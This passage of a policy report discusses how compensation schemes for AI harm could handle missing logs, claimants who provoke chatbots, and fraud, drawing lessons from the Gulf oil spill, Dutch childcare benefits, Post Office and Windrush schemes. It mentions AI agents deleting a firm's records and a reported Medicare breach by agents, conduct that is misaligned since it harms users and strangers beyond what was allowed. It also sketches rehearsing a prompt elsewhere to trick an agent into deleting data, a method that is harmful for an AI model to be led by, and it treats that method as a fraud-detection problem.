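Providers also have reasons to delete or withhold logs they know about. Yao argues that whoever controls an agent's logging should have to preserve tamper-evident records of its prompts, commands, permissions and approvals. If the records are missing or self-serving, Yao would let a court treat that as evidence of a defective design, and either assume the records would have hurt the company or make it disprove the claim. The EU's new product liability rules have a similar effect when a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence.

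A rule that providers lose every case in which they have no log would be easy to exploit. If a provider deletes its logs after 12 months, a dishonest claimant only has to wait 13 months to file. The scheme should therefore require claimants to report the harm while the logs still exist, perhaps within nine months. On the day it receives a report, the scheme should tell the provider to preserve the logs. A missing log should count against a provider that deleted it early or ignored this instruction. People who couldn't have known about the harm in time, such as victims of an undisclosed breach, need an exception.

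### When the claimant provokes the harm

OpenAI alleged that the New York Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles. The number of attempts matters because a successful transcript could look the same whether it took one try or thousands. If a chatbot gives a certain harmful answer once in 5,000 tries, someone who asks once has a 0.02% chance of getting it, but someone who asks 20,000 times has a 98% chance of getting it at least once.

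How much the number of attempts matters depends on the claim. The newspaper was suing over copying, and if a model can reproduce an article, even after many attempts, that is some evidence that it copied the article. The newspaper also replied that the opening words of its articles had been enough to make the model reproduce them. But someone who asked a chatbot for bad advice 20,000 times cannot truthfully claim that the advice caught them by surprise.

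A provider can count the attempts made from one account, so a company that accuses a claimant of provoking the AI should have to show those attempts to the compensation scheme. It shouldn't be enough to point out that people can trick chatbots. One long, confused conversation isn't good evidence of a trick either, since people in distress often repeat themselves.

But a provider can't catch a careful cheat from the log of one account. Someone could use a second account under another name to find a wording that makes an agent delete records half the time, then type it once into the firm's real account, whose log would contain only a single, slightly odd request. The provider might find the earlier attempts by searching all its accounts for the same wording, but that search is far more intrusive and would find nothing if the cheat had tested the wording on a downloaded model.

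For agents, looking at what the claimant stood to lose may be more effective. A firm that really depended on its customer database would normally have been using it that week and would have tried urgently to get it back. PocketOS, for example, spent its weekend in chaos. If the boiler firm had already moved its customers to a new system and waited until Monday afternoon to ring the hosting company, the insurer would have better grounds for suspicion than the wording of a prompt would provide.

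### What driverless cars record

Claims involving driverless cars similarly depend on establishing whether the car or a person was driving. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle must pay people injured in an accident that the vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer and manufacturer, which have engineers and lawyers, can argue about that later. The insurer can pay less if the injured person was partly to blame. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting it drive itself when that wasn't appropriate.

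The boiler firm's policy already works in much the same way, but the arrangement would be harder to apply when a stranger's agent damages a company's server. Unlike a car, whose number plate leads to an insurer, an agent can connect from a rented server with nothing to identify its user.

A driverless car can also record more of a claimant's behavior than a chatbot can. The car typically has cameras and other sensors pointing in every direction, so it may record a driver who cuts in and brakes for no reason, or a pedestrian who steps out on purpose. Criminals have long staged collisions with human drivers, but well-documented cases involving driverless cars are hard to find, perhaps because the cameras deter people or because there are still few such cars. A chatbot's log can record the whole conversation, but not what the claimant did outside it, such as rehearsing the prompt somewhere else.

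Good recordings help only if the company shares them. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Its sensors recorded the dragging, but Cruise left it out of a report to federal regulators. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

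In a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have some of the crash data. An expert working for the victims recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately, and in August 2025 a jury found the company partly liable. The expert could recover the data because a second copy existed outside Tesla's control. Chatbot users normally have no second copy, which is the main argument for signed transcripts and log escrow.

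### When defendants call real evidence fake

As fakes become more common, defendants can more easily dismiss genuine evidence as fake, which lawyers call the liar's dividend. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which the defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defendant won, but the judge overturned the result. In a 2019 criminal case, an appeals court upheld a decision to stop the defence from demonstrating how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case.

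In US federal courts, a party that offers a screenshot currently needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from a witness who saw the original usually meets that standard. The committee that drafts these courts' evidence rules has written a draft Rule 901(c) for disputes about AI fakes. A party that calls an item fake would first have to offer evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If it did, the other side would have to convince the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic.

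This would stop defendants from dismissing evidence with a bare accusation, but it could still make it hard for someone harmed by a chatbot to prove their case. Suppose a user offers a screenshot, and the chatbot's maker answers that its log contains no such conversation. That answer might well satisfy the first step, and the user would then have to persuade the judge. According to the committee's draft note, the word of a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough to do that, so an honest user who has only a screenshot could lose because the company's log is incomplete.

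The committee's reporter has also suggested a list of facts that could support an accusation of fakery. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that most of them concern a file's history rather than what anyone can see or hear in it. One such fact is that a party offered a copy without the native file. A chatbot user's screenshot is always a copy, and the provider has the original. A judge or compensation scheme should therefore not hold the missing original against the user unless the provider has produced its own log.

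A second proposal, Rule 707, concerns AI output that a party offers in place of an expert's opinion. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot's bad advice, because a claimant would offer the advice to prove that the chatbot gave it, not that it was right. It could cover the output of software that detects fakes. If a company wanted to tell a jury that such software had rated a claimant's screenshot 94% likely to be fake, it would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the software reached that result reliably. Under the draft note, courts should also consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

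Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the existing rules can deal with forgeries and that the real gap is testimony about what an AI said. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely stops an ordinary witness from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. The boiler firm's office manager could similarly tell a court that the agent had "admitted" deleting the records. An agent's explanation can be wrong, so the court should see the log instead.

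Simple computer records are easier to use. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a record by describing the system that made it and showing that the system produces accurate results. Rulemakers have discussed abolishing that provision because it confuses authenticity with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* cites a warning from the committee's reporter that abolishing it could have unintended consequences for "simple machine-generated evidence". A hosting company's deletion record would be a good example, and compensation schemes have an interest in keeping such records cheap to prove.

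Neither draft is in force. The public could comment on Rule 707 until February 2026, and the committee's parent body sent it back for more study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee has not approved Rule 901(c), partly because few judges have needed it. Brinsa describes a survey in which only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded reported a challenge to a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. That figure excludes fakes that nobody challenged, and the survey question didn't cover chat transcripts. In October 2026 the committee heard from technology experts, including an OpenAI lawyer who doubted that any scientific method could detect AI images in future. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are nevertheless "inching toward mothballing" the project.

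Insurers and funds can decide most claims without following court rules, so they could adopt the better half of Rule 901(c) now. They would reject a claim as fake only if somebody gave a specific reason that the claimant could answer.

### How long to keep the logs

All of this favours keeping detailed logs for a long time, which is bad for privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Hackers can steal what a company keeps, and courts can order the company to hand it over. In May 2025, the judge handling evidence disputes in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details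 removed, most of them written by people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

Deleting all records quickly can also destroy evidence of harm. If OpenAI had erased the records of its agents' runs after 30 days, its review might never have found the Medicare breach, which it documented on about the 54th day.

A provider can reduce this conflict by keeping some parts of the log longer than others. It could keep the commands that an agent sends to other people's systems, with their times and the permissions behind them, for two or three years. These records are usually less private than a conversation and more useful to a stranger whom the agent has harmed. The provider could delete the text of ordinary conversations much sooner and keep only the fingerprints, unless a user reports a harm. Users who wanted evidence could store their own signed transcripts.

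Leaving the text with users makes provocation easier to hide. A dishonest claimant would hand over the one transcript in which the chatbot gave terrible advice and withhold the 40 in which they were trying to get it. The fingerprints would show that 40 other conversations took place that week. The scheme could then ask to see them, but an honest claimant's other conversations might be about something private, such as a divorce. An independent examiner could instead search them for similar prompts and tell the scheme only whether there were any.

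## How public compensation funds have traded fraud against wrongful refusal

Even with careful logging, some people harmed by AI will have no record of what happened, and a compensation scheme will have to decide how much of their claims to accept without proof. Governments, courts and companies have faced the same decision after other disasters. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a fund quickly assessed hundreds of thousands of losses. The Dutch government paid €30,000, after a light check, to parents it had wrongly accused of benefit fraud. In the UK, people whom the Post Office had blamed for errors made by its own software could choose between a fixed sum and a full assessment. Victims of the Windrush immigration scandal, also in the UK, had to prove their losses in detail.

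### The Gulf of Mexico: individual losses at speed

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and spilling nearly five million barrels of oil. BP set aside $20 billion for claims. That August, Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the fund for victims of the 11 September attacks, opened the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, which mostly paid for lost earnings. In a year it received 947,892 claims from 528,994 claimants in all 50 states and 36 foreign countries, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

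The fund had by then paid more than $5 billion on 359,441 claims, or 38%, and denied 430,000, according to the Associated Press (2011). Insurance Journal put the denials at "more than 300,000", perhaps because it counted claims with missing documents separately. Neither figure measures fraud, because someone who had worked on a shrimp boat for cash and had no payslips could be denied along with someone who had invented the job.

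Claimants who had received an emergency payment could close their case by taking a fixed $5,000, or $25,000 for a business, without sending more documents. In return, they gave up the right to sue. A waiter who had lost $1,500 in tips would have gained from this, and so would anyone who had lied to get the emergency payment. A charter captain who had lost $60,000 would have had to document the loss and wait.

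The US Justice Department later commissioned an audit. BDO Consulting's *Independent Evaluation of the Gulf Coast Claims Facility* (2012) describes how auditors tested tens of thousands of claims, then searched the database for others with the same errors. They found that the fund had underpaid 7,300 people and businesses by a total of $64 million, according to Courthouse News' *$64 Million More in Oil Spill Claims Paid*. That is about 1% of the $6.2 billion that the Justice Department says the fund paid to more than 220,000 claimants.

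But the auditors were looking for claimants the fund had underpaid. Nobody added up the overpayments or tried to recover them. The auditors also didn't judge whether the fund had used the right legal test of causation. So the 1% leaves out dishonest claims that the fund paid, as well as honest claims that it correctly refused under rules that may have been too strict.

### When a pattern in the accounts replaces proof

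In 2012 a court-supervised settlement between BP and the claimants replaced Feinberg's fund. Businesses in the worst-hit coastal areas no longer had to prove that the spill had caused their losses. A business further inland could qualify if, for example, its revenue fell by at least 15% over three consecutive months after the spill and rose by at least 10% in the same months of 2011. Like the vaccine program, this test presumed causation, but it used a firm's accounts instead of a medical record.

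Revenue can fall and recover for many other reasons. Suppose the spill had no effect on 10,000 inland firms, but 5% of them lost a big customer that summer and replaced it the next year. About 500 firms could then claim with honest accounts, so better fraud detection wouldn't have helped. BP complained about such payments, and gave the example of a phone shop whose building had burned down before the spill. But BP had agreed to the formula, and in 2014 a federal appeals court held BP to it.

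By April 2015 BP's oil spill settlement had paid $5.037 billion to 62,162 claimants, according to IBTimes UK's *BP oil spill settlement* (2015), an average of about $81,000 each. BP had raised its estimate of the total cost from $7.8 billion to $9.9 billion, according to The Energy Year. It had also tried to remove the settlement's administrator for paying people the spill had not harmed, but dropped the attempt, citing new steps against fraud.

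Prosecutors won convictions against claimants who had invented jobs or lost wages. In the most ambitious case, a law firm said it represented more than 40,000 deckhands, and BP later argued that this number had inflated the $2.3 billion set aside for the seafood industry. Many of the supposed clients had never agreed to be represented. In 2016 a jury acquitted the firm's lead lawyer but convicted people who had gathered the names. If BP was right, invented claimants can make a fund more expensive even when none of them is paid, because the parties may base its size on the number of claimants.

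The search for fraud also hurt honest people. In December 2015, hundreds of fishing claimants were mistakenly flagged as potential fraud cases under the settlement, and correcting the mistake took several months, according to SeafoodSource's *BP completes oil spill payments, complaints remain* (2016). The formula also didn't bring the process to a quick end. The last appeals were over only by January 2021, according to an order of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2021).

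Workers who fell ill after cleaning up the oil had a separate settlement with much stricter rules. The Daily Climate's *Settlement for BP oil spill workers falls short of expectations*, a summary of an Associated Press investigation, reports that 79% of those paid received no more than $1,300. A hotel could show its losses from its accounts and use a formula to establish that the spill had caused them, while a worker with a chronic cough had to connect it to the oil. Compensation for AI harm could easily develop the same imbalance, with firms recovering lost revenue while people with psychological injuries get a token sum.

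### The Netherlands: €30,000 after a light check

For years, the Dutch tax authority treated honest parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters. From 2013, its software scored applications for risk, based partly on nationality. The authority stopped parents' benefits and demanded back past payments, which led to severe debt, divorces and children being taken into care, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

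At first the Dutch government expected to help more than 20,000 parents at a cost of about €500 million, including €110 million for administration. Staff examined each case in detail, which was slow. In December 2020, after a damning parliamentary report, ministers promised victims €30,000 each as a quick gesture. The tax authority knew of about 9,000 victims, and the responsible minister thought the payment would be enough for about half of them, according to Nextens.

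Applicants who passed a light first check received the €30,000. They could then have a full assessment, in which a caseworker went through the records for each year and listened to the parent's account. The full assessment awarded material damages of 25% of the amount the parent wrongly lost, and €500 for every six months the problem lasted. A parent whose award came to less than €30,000 still received €30,000.

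By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the Dutch government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministry of Finance's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Of the rest, roughly 20,000 failed the full assessment and nearly 6,000 withdrew.

#### Whom the light check missed

The light check often missed genuine victims. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch lower house, reports that 14,805 parents failed the light check but passed the full assessment, a third of all recognised victims. Another 5,286 people gave up after failing the light check. Roughly two in five of those who carried on turned out to be victims, so some of those who gave up probably were too, although people with weak cases had more reason to stop.

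The light check also saved less work than ministers had hoped. Only 3,337 parents, about 12% of those who passed the light check, took the €30,000 and declined the full assessment. A full assessment could raise the payment but never lower it, so parents had little reason to decline one. For about 60% of recognised victims, the full assessment left the payment at €30,000.

#### Whether it paid the wrong people

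In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents were not victims. The dispute concerns letters that the tax authority was supposed to send, asking for information, before it stopped a parent's benefit. If it had stopped the benefit without sending one, the compensation staff could treat this as evidence of bias against the parent. They believed the records of these letters were incomplete, so they accepted a parent's word that no letter had come.

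The records existed, and government auditors concluded in early 2026 that they were reliable. NL Times reported that, according to NRC's sources, ministers had known about the records and blocked their use because they feared seeming to distrust parents again. Palmen (2026), writing as the minister in charge, gives a milder account in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Palmen (Financiën)*. Palmen acknowledges that staff had warned before 2024 that so many missing letters were implausible, but dates the first concrete sign of a usable database to the summer of 2024.

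Palmen also disputes the figure of 20,000. A missing letter was never enough on its own to make someone a victim, and the database shows only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded. Some parents took their papers to a tax office counter, where staff didn't always register them properly. These are good reasons to doubt the exact number, but Palmen accepts that the tax authority is unlikely to have lost replies on a large scale, and that 87% of parents replied to the letters. It would be surprising if only a few of the payments were wrong.

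If the payments were wrong, most of these parents probably didn't commit fraud. Someone can honestly forget a letter from 2011, especially after years of threatening post from the same office. Some claims were also very weak. The progress report records 277 objections from refused applicants who had no children or had never received childcare benefit.

The Dutch government has decided not to reassess anyone or ask for money back. The Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, explains that reassessment would be impractical and would cause parents great anxiety. Both reasons are sensible, but a random check of 400 payments, with a guarantee that no one would have to repay anything, would still show the share of wrong payments to within about five percentage points.

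#### What the light check cost later

If NRC's figure is right, the €30,000 payments to the wrong people came to at least €600 million. The full cost would be higher, because recognised parents also received other help. The government cancelled their public debts and paid off many of their private ones. It gave their children about €7,000 each on average, and their former partners could receive €10,000. Wrongly accepting a parent with two children after the light check could therefore cost the state about €44,000, before any debt relief or payment to a former partner.

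The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, or almost €158,000 for each recognised parent. Basic compensation made up about €1.7 billion of this. The budget is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The ministry expects to spend about a quarter of the €4.3 billion budgeted from 2026 onwards on administration. That quarter is roughly ten times the €110 million it first planned for the entire operation.

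Genuine victims have waited longer as a result. In *Notitie verbetervoorstellen voor de hersteloperatie toeslagen vanuit het perspectief van ouders*, Scheltema, Visser and Van Zutphen (2025) warned that the operation was stalling at the expense of people the government had seriously harmed, and was entangling them in a new bureaucracy. By the end of 2025, judges had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it missed the date in 14,083 of those cases. The office was deciding nearly 70,000 applications, so false and mistaken claims must have contributed to the queue, but so did the promise of a full assessment for everyone.

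#### Fixed amounts for further losses

Parents can claim more if their losses, such as a lost home or damaged health, went beyond the basic compensation. Originally a committee calculated each loss individually. The ministry estimates that clearing the committee's queue this way would have taken another ten to twenty years, so it is moving parents to two faster routes, which share a list of fixed amounts for particular kinds of loss. Parents either enter their losses on a government website or tell their story to a foundation, which works out the amount.

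The website can produce an offer in a month and the foundation takes about three times as long, yet four in five parents choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In September 2026 the foundation was finishing about 300 cases a month and needed to finish at least 675. Parents may not trust a website run by the government that harmed them. Many people harmed by a chatbot might also distrust a claim form from the chatbot's maker, particularly if another chatbot answered their questions.

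Parents whose losses are too large for the fixed amounts can still ask for an individual calculation, but they have to show that the benefit problems probably caused each loss, and how large it was. This division is reasonable because it keeps the expensive checks for the largest claims. Even so, the government expects to miss its target of finishing by the end of 2027, and a year's delay costs about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

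### The Post Office: when the wrongdoer has the records

The British Post Office scandal is the closest of the four to AI harm, because it began with people trusting a computer's output. Sub-postmasters ran local branches and had to make up any shortfall in the accounts. From 1999 those accounts came from Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu, and some of the shortfalls it displayed did not exist. Many sub-postmasters paid the Post Office thousands of pounds they didn't owe, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

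A sub-postmaster who claimed in 2020 for a shortfall from 2003 usually had few papers left. The Post Office had often suspended people and locked them out of their own branches, and it had since deleted many of its older records. Its first large compensation scheme therefore allowed a claimant who couldn't prove a loss to receive all or part of the money if that was fair in the circumstances. Few strangers could exploit this rule, because the Post Office generally knew who had run each branch.

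The rule didn't guarantee fair offers. The Post Office had wrongly accused people, and it also ran this scheme and made them offers. In July 2025 Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge leading the public inquiry, found that the Post Office and its advisers had too often been "unnecessarily adversarial" over large and difficult claims, which had pushed settlements down. The government's scheme was also slow and contested. Sir Alan Bates, who led the sub-postmasters' campaign, said in May 2025 that its final offer to him was 49.2% of his claim.

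Ministers introduced fixed sums to speed up compensation. From 2024, people without convictions could generally take £75,000 instead of having their losses assessed, and people with overturned convictions could take £600,000. Unlike the Dutch payment, these sums settled the claim, so each one reduced the number of cases waiting. By June 2025 the schemes had together paid about £1.04 billion to more than 7,300 people.

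The fixed sum of £75,000 overpays someone who lost £2,000 and was never prosecuted, and it gives people with no real shortfall a reason to say they had one. It can also underpay, because a sub-postmaster who lost £150,000 but has no papers, no lawyer and little energy left might well accept it. The scheme would count that as a successful claim. Free legal advice before the choice would help, and it would cost little compared with what a claimant could lose by accepting too low a sum.

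Lawsuits had been a poor alternative. In 2019 the Post Office settled with Bates and 554 others for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took about four fifths of it, leaving each claimant roughly £20,000. The government later set up a separate scheme to pay them properly.

Parliament accepted the risk of paying guilty people more openly than the Dutch government did. In May 2024 it overturned hundreds of convictions by law, without examining each case, although a few of those convicted may have stolen money. To claim compensation, each person has to sign a statement that they did not commit the offence, and a false statement could lead to prosecution for fraud. Signing is little burden for an honest person, but it probably deters few liars, since prosecutors would have to prove a theft from 20 years ago with the same unreliable accounts.

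### Windrush: demanding proof

People who came to the UK from Commonwealth countries before 1973 generally had the right to stay, but many had never received papers to show it. When the government tightened immigration checks in the 2010s, some of them lost jobs, homes or medical treatment, and officials detained or deported others. The department responsible, the Home Office, had destroyed old landing cards that might have helped them. In April 2019 it opened a compensation scheme and asked claimants for detailed evidence of each loss.

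People who had been harmed because they lacked documents then struggled to get the documents they needed to claim compensation. A woman whose employer dismissed her in 2012 because she couldn't prove her immigration status might need a letter from that employer, which might have closed. The Home Office's early guidance to caseworkers required proof of some losses beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction. The Home Office later changed this to the balance of probabilities.

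The Home Office had expected about 15,000 eligible people. By the end of September 2021, about a fifth of that number had applied and fewer than 6% had received any money. At least 23 people had died after applying but before receiving compensation. Demanding proof also took up staff time. Government auditors found in 2021 that a case took 154 hours, when the Home Office had planned for 30.

In December 2020 the Home Office raised the Windrush Compensation Scheme's minimum award for the effect on a person's life from £250 to £10,000, and began to pay it before settling the rest of the claim. The scheme then paid out more in four months than in the previous 20, and had paid more than £100 million by the end of 2025.

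Take-up was low partly because of the evidence claimants needed, but also because some were afraid to send the required personal details to the department that had threatened to deport them. The estimate of 15,000 eligible people was uncertain, and the Home Office later lowered it to 11,500. Even on the lower figure, most eligible people had not applied after two and a half years.

### Which errors followed from which rule

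| Fund | What a claimant had to show | What it paid | Best-documented error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf fund, 2010 to 2012 | Lost earnings, or an earlier emergency payment | The assessed loss, or a fixed $5,000 or $25,000 | Underpaid 7,300 claimants |
| Gulf settlement, from 2012 | For many firms, a fall and recovery in revenue | The loss calculated from accounts | Paid firms that the spill may not have harmed |
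| Dutch childcare benefits | Unfair treatment, with doubts resolved for the parent | At least €30,000 | Refused 14,805 victims at first, and may have paid 20,000 non-victims |
| Post Office | A shortfall or an overturned conviction | A fixed sum or the assessed loss | Made low offers on large claims |
| Windrush | Evidence of each loss | The assessed loss, later with a minimum | Paid few eligible people in the early years |

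The Dutch figures are the most useful here because they include large errors in both directions. They show that a light check is not necessarily more generous than a full one. The Dutch light check turned away thousands of victims because it relied on what staff could quickly find in the tax authority's systems, and the full assessment may have accepted thousands of non-victims because it relied on what parents remembered. The remedy for both was better use of the records, including the letter database. A scheme for AI harm should therefore find out which logs exist before it decides what to presume when a log is missing.

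Flat payments raised the cost of wrongly deciding who was a victim. The Gulf fund could misjudge a fisherman's earnings by a few thousand dollars and still pay close to the right amount. For a Dutch parent, one decision about a letter could make a difference of €30,000, and often much more once debt relief and payments to children followed. An AI fund that uses flat payments should recheck an accepted claim before that acceptance leads to others.

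Both sets of Gulf rules worked mainly for people with financial records or payslips. The Windrush rules failed many people because missing papers had caused their losses in the first place. Neither result depended on the claimants' honesty. Many people harmed by chatbots have only their own testimony and perhaps a doctor's notes, so they are much more like the Windrush claimants than a Florida hotel with financial records.

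None of these funds can show how much it paid on fraudulent claims. The number of Gulf convictions depends partly on how hard anyone looked for fraud, as do insurers' totals for detected fraud. The Dutch operation counted almost no fraud, mostly because of a decision to believe parents. The share of claims paid doesn't measure fraud either. The Gulf fund had paid 38% of its claims after a year and the Dutch government recognised 63% of its applicants, but these figures aren't comparable because one counts claims and the other counts people, and either fund could have refused too many or too few.

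Wrongful refusals are easier to count than fraudulent payments, because some of the people refused ask for another review, while someone paid for a false claim has no reason to. The Dutch total of 14,805 exists only because the government offered a second assessment to everyone who failed the first. Published figures will therefore tend to make generous funds look more accurate than they are, and a fund that never offers a second assessment can make its refusals look accurate too.

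## Payment terms and penalties that make lying less worthwhile

Besides deciding whom to believe, a compensation scheme can reduce what a successful lie pays and increase the penalty for a failed one. Insurers use terms such as the excess, and under English law a customer who exaggerates part of a claim loses all of it. Nearly all of these measures also leave honest claimants worse off.

### Excesses, caps and partial cover

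An excess, such as the £100 used by UK banks, removes the profit from very small false claims but hardly affects large ones. It is hardest on honest people with small losses, because someone who loses £150 must bear two thirds of it themselves.

An excess can also encourage exaggeration. A firm that loses £3,000 under a policy with a £500 excess can recover all of it by claiming £3,500, and some people who would never invent a loss may think that's fair. Two economists who studied car insurance in Quebec found that drivers with a higher excess reported larger losses, even after allowing for the small accidents they didn't report. The effect showed up in accidents that involved no other vehicle, where a witness was less likely, and many AI harms also have no witness.

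Under partial cover, the scheme pays a fixed share of the loss, such as 80%. This reduces the gain from each extra pound claimed, but a firm that invents a £10,000 loss still gains £8,000, and an honest firm that loses £50,000 must bear £10,000 of it itself. Partial cover is probably more useful for keeping firms careful with their agents than for stopping fraud.

A cap on each payment limits how much the scheme can lose to one lie, but it undercompensates people with very large genuine losses. An annual cap per person also stops the same liar from coming back, as long as they can't open an account under another name. If liars know that a scheme audits only claims above £1,000, many will probably claim just under that, say £990, so the scheme should audit some of those claims at random too.

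All these terms, like nitpicking, are harder to justify for strangers, because they pay no premium that could be lowered in return. The EU's old product liability rules made people bear the first €500 of property damage, but the revised directive drops this requirement.

### What happened when Quebec insurers paid more than a car was worth

Car insurance normally pays what the car was worth just before the loss. *Replacement cost and replacement insurance*, from Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, gives the example of a truck that cost $30,000 new and is now worth $10,000. Ordinary cover pays up to $10,000. Drivers can buy additional cover for the loss in value, typically for the first two years. An owner with this cover can profit from a theft, and the profit grows as the car ages until the cover ends.

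The same two economists tested whether this affected theft claims. They used a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how likely an owner was to make a theft claim on a given car. Owners were more likely to claim when the car had replacement cover, particularly towards the end of that cover.

The timing is suggestive because ordinary thieves don't know when a car's insurance is about to change. Some owners may have invented a theft while they could still get a new car. Others may have taken less care about where they parked. The economists acknowledged that their method couldn't show that the extra claims were fraudulent. Either way, the cover increased the number of claims, and therefore premiums.

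The pattern is also weak evidence about any one owner. Suppose owners report 10 thefts a year for every 1,000 cars without the cover and 12 for every 1,000 with it. Even if fraud explains the whole difference, 10 of those 12 claims are genuine. Insurers still use timing as evidence in individual cases. ChAD, which oversees insurance brokers and claims adjusters in Quebec, describes a case in which an insurer accused a driver of burning his own vehicle. The insurer pointed out that his replacement cover was about to expire and that he had tried and failed to sell the vehicle. These are good reasons to investigate a claim, but they don't prove arson.

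An AI scheme creates the same temptation if it pays more than the claimant lost. Suppose the boiler firm's old database is worth £5,000 and a new customer system costs £30,000. If the insurer pays for the new system, a firm that was about to replace the database anyway has a reason to let an agent delete it. The insurer should instead pay to restore the old records. If it has to pay for a replacement, it should reduce the payment gradually as the old system ages, so that there is no final month in which a loss is especially profitable.

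### Repairing the damage instead of paying cash

A scheme can avoid overpaying by arranging repairs instead of paying cash. The boiler firm's insurer could hire a data recovery company, which would be useless to a firm whose records were intact. The recovery company would also see whether the firm had a spare copy, which would help the insurer check the claim.

Honest claimants lose some choice, since the insurer may pick the cheapest repairer and the firm has to let strangers into its customer records. Some in-kind offers are also worth little to anyone. In the 2019 settlement over the Equifax data breach, victims could choose free credit monitoring or, if they already had monitoring, up to $125 in cash. So many chose cash that US regulators soon warned them to expect far less than $125, because the money for this option was limited to $31 million. The demand shows how much more attractive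 cash was, though not that the people who chose it were lying.

For distress, a fund could pay a therapist directly for a course of treatment, which few people who had invented their distress would want to attend. The fund would still owe something for the suffering itself, and would probably have to pay that in cash.

### Paying in stages and asking for money back

A scheme can pay part of a claim at once and the rest after an audit. An honest firm can then use the first payment to hire temporary staff while it waits, and a liar who fails the audit gets nothing more.

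The scheme can also demand that payment back. In a 2005 English case, the Court of Appeal let an insurer recover interim payments on a valid claim, even though the customer began to exaggerate only after receiving them. But a scheme can recover money only from someone it can find who still has it. An insurer has its policyholder's address, but a settlement fund that sent a gift card to an invented person has nobody to pursue.

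Demanding money back can do enormous harm to honest people, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed. A scheme should therefore recover money only after it has shown that the claimant lied, and should set a date after which it won't reopen a payment because of an honest mistake. Otherwise, a family that has spent its compensation on a new floor could have to repay it years later because someone misread a log.

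### Paying when a measured event happens

Some insurance pays a fixed sum when an independent measurement reaches a set level, whatever the customer lost. For example, a policy might pay a shop £200 for every hour that its cloud provider is down. The shop can't increase its payout by exaggerating its losses or forging invoices. An AI policy could pay every business using an AI customer service agent when the agent's maker reports an outage.

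The payment won't match the loss. A shop that was closed that day gets £200 an hour despite losing nothing, while one that loses £5,000 in an hour of Christmas trading gets the same £200. The measurement also has to be outside the claimant's control. A policy that paid whenever an agent deleted more than 1,000 records would let the boiler firm trigger its own payment by typing one instruction.

Even when claimants can't cause the event, they may be able to predict it. In 2020, police in the Chinese city of Nanjing arrested a woman who had collected about three million yuan from flight delay insurance. She had bought policies in relatives' names on flights she expected to be late, without intending to travel. The delays were real, so checking them would not have exposed her. A scheme can guard against this by selling cover only to people who depend on the service and limiting each of them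 to one policy.

### How English law punishes a false claim

If insurers refused only the false part of a claim, customers would have little to lose by exaggerating. A judge quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *Versloot* ruling described how such a customer might think about the fraud: "if it is unsuccessful, I will lose nothing." English law therefore makes a customer who exaggerates lose the genuine part of the claim too. Parliament kept this rule in the Insurance Act 2015.

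Forfeiture deters small exaggerations much better than large ones. Suppose the boiler firm has really lost £9,000. If it claims £10,000, it gains £1,000 if it isn't caught and loses £9,000 if it is, so lying pays only if the chance of being caught is below 10%. If it claims £28,000, it could gain £19,000 and still lose only £9,000, so lying pays if that chance is below about 68%. Larger lies are easier to notice, but forfeiture doesn't penalise a firm that invents its whole claim, because the firm has no real loss for which it could have been compensated.

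Those people face other penalties. Lord Hughes, one of the judges, pointed out that a customer who lies commits a crime and, if caught, loses credibility in any dispute, may have to pay heavy legal costs, and will probably lose the policy and struggle to buy another. But he thought the risk of prosecution was relatively slight. There is also little evidence of how much forfeiture deters anyone. Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, accepted that this criticism had some force but said courts can rarely measure such effects.

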